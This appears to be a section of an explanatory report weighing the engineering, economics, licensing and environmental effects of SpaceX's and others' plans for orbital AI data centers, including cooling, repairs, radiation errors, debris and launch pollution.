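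### Heat, repairs and links to Earth

Nearly all the power a satellite's chips use becomes heat, which the satellite has to radiate away. There are "basic physical limits" to this, as the astrophysicist Adam Becker said in ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), but they don't rule out computing in orbit. A radiator at 60 degrees Celsius gives off about 630 watts per square meter from each side. A 100 kW satellite would need about 80 square meters of two-sided radiator, and somewhat more to offset warmth from the Earth and the Sun. That is less than a third of the area of its solar panels.

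Parrack and Moorhouse likewise found cooling "surprisingly manageable" and possibly cheaper than on Earth. The harder problem is carrying heat from a few small, very hot chips to a large, light radiator, using pipes and pumps that must work for years. Google's prototype can run its chips for only minutes at a time, which shows that engineers have not yet solved this at a useful scale.

Repairs are a bigger handicap. Technicians at Google replace failed TPUs by hand, which costs little on the ground but is impractical in orbit. Brandon Lucia of Carnegie Mellon told NPR that upkeep in space multiplies cost and complexity by ten, or perhaps a hundred. The simplest remedy is to launch spare chips. Without spares, each failure leaves panels and radiators with nothing to power or cool. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that an orbital data center might need about 38% more of this supporting equipment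 over five years. If it cost $20 billion per gigawatt, the same as the non-server part of the campus above, the extra equipment would cost $7.6 billion per gigawatt, enough to buy more than 14 years of electricity at $60 per MWh.

Radiation can also flip a bit inside a chip and silently change the result of a calculation. Google's researchers tested a TPU in a proton beam and found an error rate that implies about nine such errors per chip each year in orbit. For a chip answering one query a second, that is about one error in 3 million answers, which users would hardly notice. Training is more vulnerable because the chips keep building on one another's results. On 10,000 chips, the same rate would produce about ten silent errors every hour. The researchers say the effect on training needs more study.

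Training also needs very fast connections between chips. Google's researchers want links of about 10 terabits per second between satellites, while commercial laser links carry at most a hundredth of that. They propose flying the satellites close together, because the light a receiver collects falls with the square of the distance. In one design, 81 satellites fly within a kilometer of the cluster's center, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. In a laboratory test, the team has sent 0.8 terabits per second each way. Even if the design works, 81 satellites of 100 kW each would supply about 8 MW, less than 1% of the power of the largest campuses. Very big training jobs would have to run across many clusters or stay on the ground.

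The link to Earth matters less for text than for video or the huge data sets used in training, which would need far more capacity. A million people reading answers at 100 words a second would need about 5 gigabits per second in total. NASA sent 200 gigabits per second from orbit by laser in 2023, but turbulence and cloud can interrupt a beam. Google has no network like SpaceX's Starlink. SpaceX plans to route its traffic mostly by laser, including through its Starlink satellites, according to a notice from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), which licenses satellites' use of radio.

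These limits make orbital data centers better suited to running trained models than to training new ones, and Parrack and Moorhouse expect them to be used that way, at least early on. Answering users' requests is a large and growing part of AI computing, so the market would still be big. But the campuses that train models, which are among the largest and most contested, would need sites on Earth for longer. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a technical review from August, adds that the software has to cope with changing connections, temperatures and power supplies, and that many problems remain before such systems can offer reliable service at scale.

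### Forecasts from SpaceX and its critics

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said early in 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. He has also posted that the computing SpaceX deploys in orbit each month will probably overtake computing on Earth around the end of 2028. SpaceX expects its first deployments as early as 2028, although Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, reported that they could come in 2027. Just to match the expected growth in the United States, SpaceX would need to launch about 7,200 satellites of 100 kW every month. Musk's forecast for 2028 is very unlikely to come true, because SpaceX took years to launch its first 10,000 satellites, which were much smaller.

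SpaceX was more cautious in the documents for its stock market listing. It warned investors of "unproven technologies" and said its orbital data centers might never become commercially viable. Companies list every risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean SpaceX expects to fail.

Parrack and Moorhouse make the best case for optimism. They expect orbital data centers to provide no meaningful share of computing before 2030, but to compete on cost with today's data centers on Earth within three to five years of May 2026. This depends almost entirely on SpaceX reusing Starship as successfully as it has reused its Falcon rockets. Their estimate also assumes that AI doesn't transform the economy first.

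Beals expects the wait to be longer than five years, which fits the mid-2030s date for launches at $200 per kilogram. He told NPR that some computing jobs will suit Earth and others will suit space, and that most computing might move to orbit only in the very long run. His caution deserves weight because he has reason to be hopeful about his own project. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because both depend on Starship and the earlier one assumes that the rocket's development stays on schedule.

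Corio, who was much more skeptical, said that computing in orbit could cost up to 100 times as much as on the ground and that the industry should explore "all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial." The hundredfold figure is believable for satellites like the prototype. Supplying 1 GW would take a million of them, and Chanos's $5 trillion would allow $5 million for each, which is not much for a small experimental spacecraft. The figure is a poor guide to larger, mass-produced satellites. Launching 1 GW at $1,500 per kilogram would cost about $30 billion, so building the satellites would have to account for almost all of a hundredfold gap.

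The investment site TIKR calculated that a data center that pays for itself in a year on Earth could take a decade to do so in orbit if it cost ten times as much, and a century if it cost 100 times as much. Since the satellites last about five years, it would lose money in either case. By the same reasoning, a data center in orbit could cost almost five times as much as one on the ground and still break even, if rents stayed as high as SpaceX says they are. High rents would therefore help orbit more than cheap sunlight would, but they would also cover the cost of expensive power on Earth.

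Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea "ridiculous" under current conditions, while Nvidia has prepared a computing module for orbital data centers. Both companies have commercial interests, as does Google, whose parent, Alphabet, owned 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025. Marcia Smith reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that studies the use of space, lists nine companies planning orbital data centers, five of them American. The number of companies suggests that interest in the idea extends beyond Musk, but so far they have mostly filed plans.

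### Licensing a million satellites

SpaceX needed far fewer permissions for its Starmind constellation than O'Leary Digital needs for one campus in Utah. It applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 for up to a million satellites and won approval on 25 November. A million satellites at 100 kW each would supply 100 GW, more than the Berkeley researchers expect all American data centers to draw on average in 2030.

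SpaceX's license requires it to launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. It could launch sooner, but it could also hold the license for seven years without relieving any shortage on Earth. Google would need its own license for a large constellation. Of the American companies on the Secure World Foundation's list, only SpaceX had such a license by late November.

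Many people objected to SpaceX's plan, and the American Astronomical Society, the satellite company Viasat and Amazon's satellite business asked the FCC to reject it. Viasat and Amazon compete with SpaceX, so they have a reason to want delay. The FCC found that the plan met its rules on debris and said it had no authority over effects on astronomy or the environment. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX had argued that the main federal law on environmental review does not cover operations in space, and that other agencies already review its launches.

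People would therefore still object to data centers in orbit, but most of the officials who can act on such objections on the ground would have no authority there. A planning board of a few residents stopped the data center in Westfield. Astronomers have no similar board to appeal to, and their society complained that no other licensing agency can take their concerns into account. Opponents can still sue or lobby Congress, and other countries' governments may object to satellites that pass overhead.

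### Debris and the night sky

SpaceX says its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up. It also reports only one dead satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. The volume figure is not very reassuring, because satellites travel at more than 7 kilometers per second and cross one another's paths. In the layout SpaceX described in March, some rings would each hold more than 11,000 satellites, about 4 kilometers apart.

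The safety record is better evidence, but it comes mostly from lower orbits, where thin air drags a dead satellite down within a few years. SpaceX plans to put the new satellites between 686 and 1,002 kilometers, where a dead satellite can stay up for decades or centuries. If 1% of a million failed before SpaceX could steer them down, 10,000 large objects would drift through busy orbits. Becker warned that collisions could set off a chain of others, which would threaten weather and communications satellites too. SpaceX plans to test each satellite at a low altitude before raising it, which should catch early failures but not later ones.

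The same layout weakens the argument that satellites would have constant sunlight, because only about half of them would be in orbits that can follow the line between day and night. The others would circle closer to the equator and spend a quarter to a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, so they would need batteries or have to pause computing.

Each SpaceX satellite would be 70 to 75 meters long, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Astronomers expect satellites this large to be extremely bright and to stay visible for longer periods. SpaceX aims to keep them just too faint to see with the naked eye, as astronomers have recommended, by shading and tilting their surfaces. But the FCC says it can't regulate effects on astronomy, so the license doesn't require SpaceX to meet that target. The satellites would also glow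 in infrared as they shed heat, and there is no accepted standard for that glow.

CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* (2026) quotes an expert who said orbital data centers would be "visible from everybody's backyard." If that proved true, moving data centers into orbit would extend one local complaint, the sight of them, to the whole country. People might mind a moving light less than a humming building next door, but nobody has polled them on which they would prefer.

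### Pollution and launch sites

SpaceX calls orbit the most environmentally responsible way to meet demand for AI. It has a good case on carbon dioxide. If a Starship flight burned about 1,500 metric tons of methane, the 100 or so flights needed for 1 GW would emit roughly 400,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide. Gas plants supplying 1 GW for five years would emit about 16 million metric tons. The comparison leaves out emissions from making the satellites, and it is much less favorable to orbit if the alternative on Earth is nuclear or solar power.

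The effects on the upper atmosphere are less certain. Rockets release soot and water vapor that linger there, and satellites leave metal particles when they burn up. If each satellite lasted five years, a constellation of a million would need 200,000 replacements a year. If SpaceX disposed of the old ones by re-entry, about 550 would burn up every day. The company acknowledges gaps in the science and promises to start with far fewer satellites and measure the effects before it expands. That is sensible, but SpaceX itself would decide whether its constellation had grown too large.

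Rocket launches also disturb people who live near launch sites. In 2024 the California Coastal Commission voted against more SpaceX launches from Vandenberg, the base from which Google's prototype later flew, after people along the coast had complained of sonic booms. The military increased the launches anyway. A program of 900 Starship flights a year would average more than two a day. It would shift the burden from towns that would otherwise host data centers to communities near a few launch sites, which would face noise and closures.
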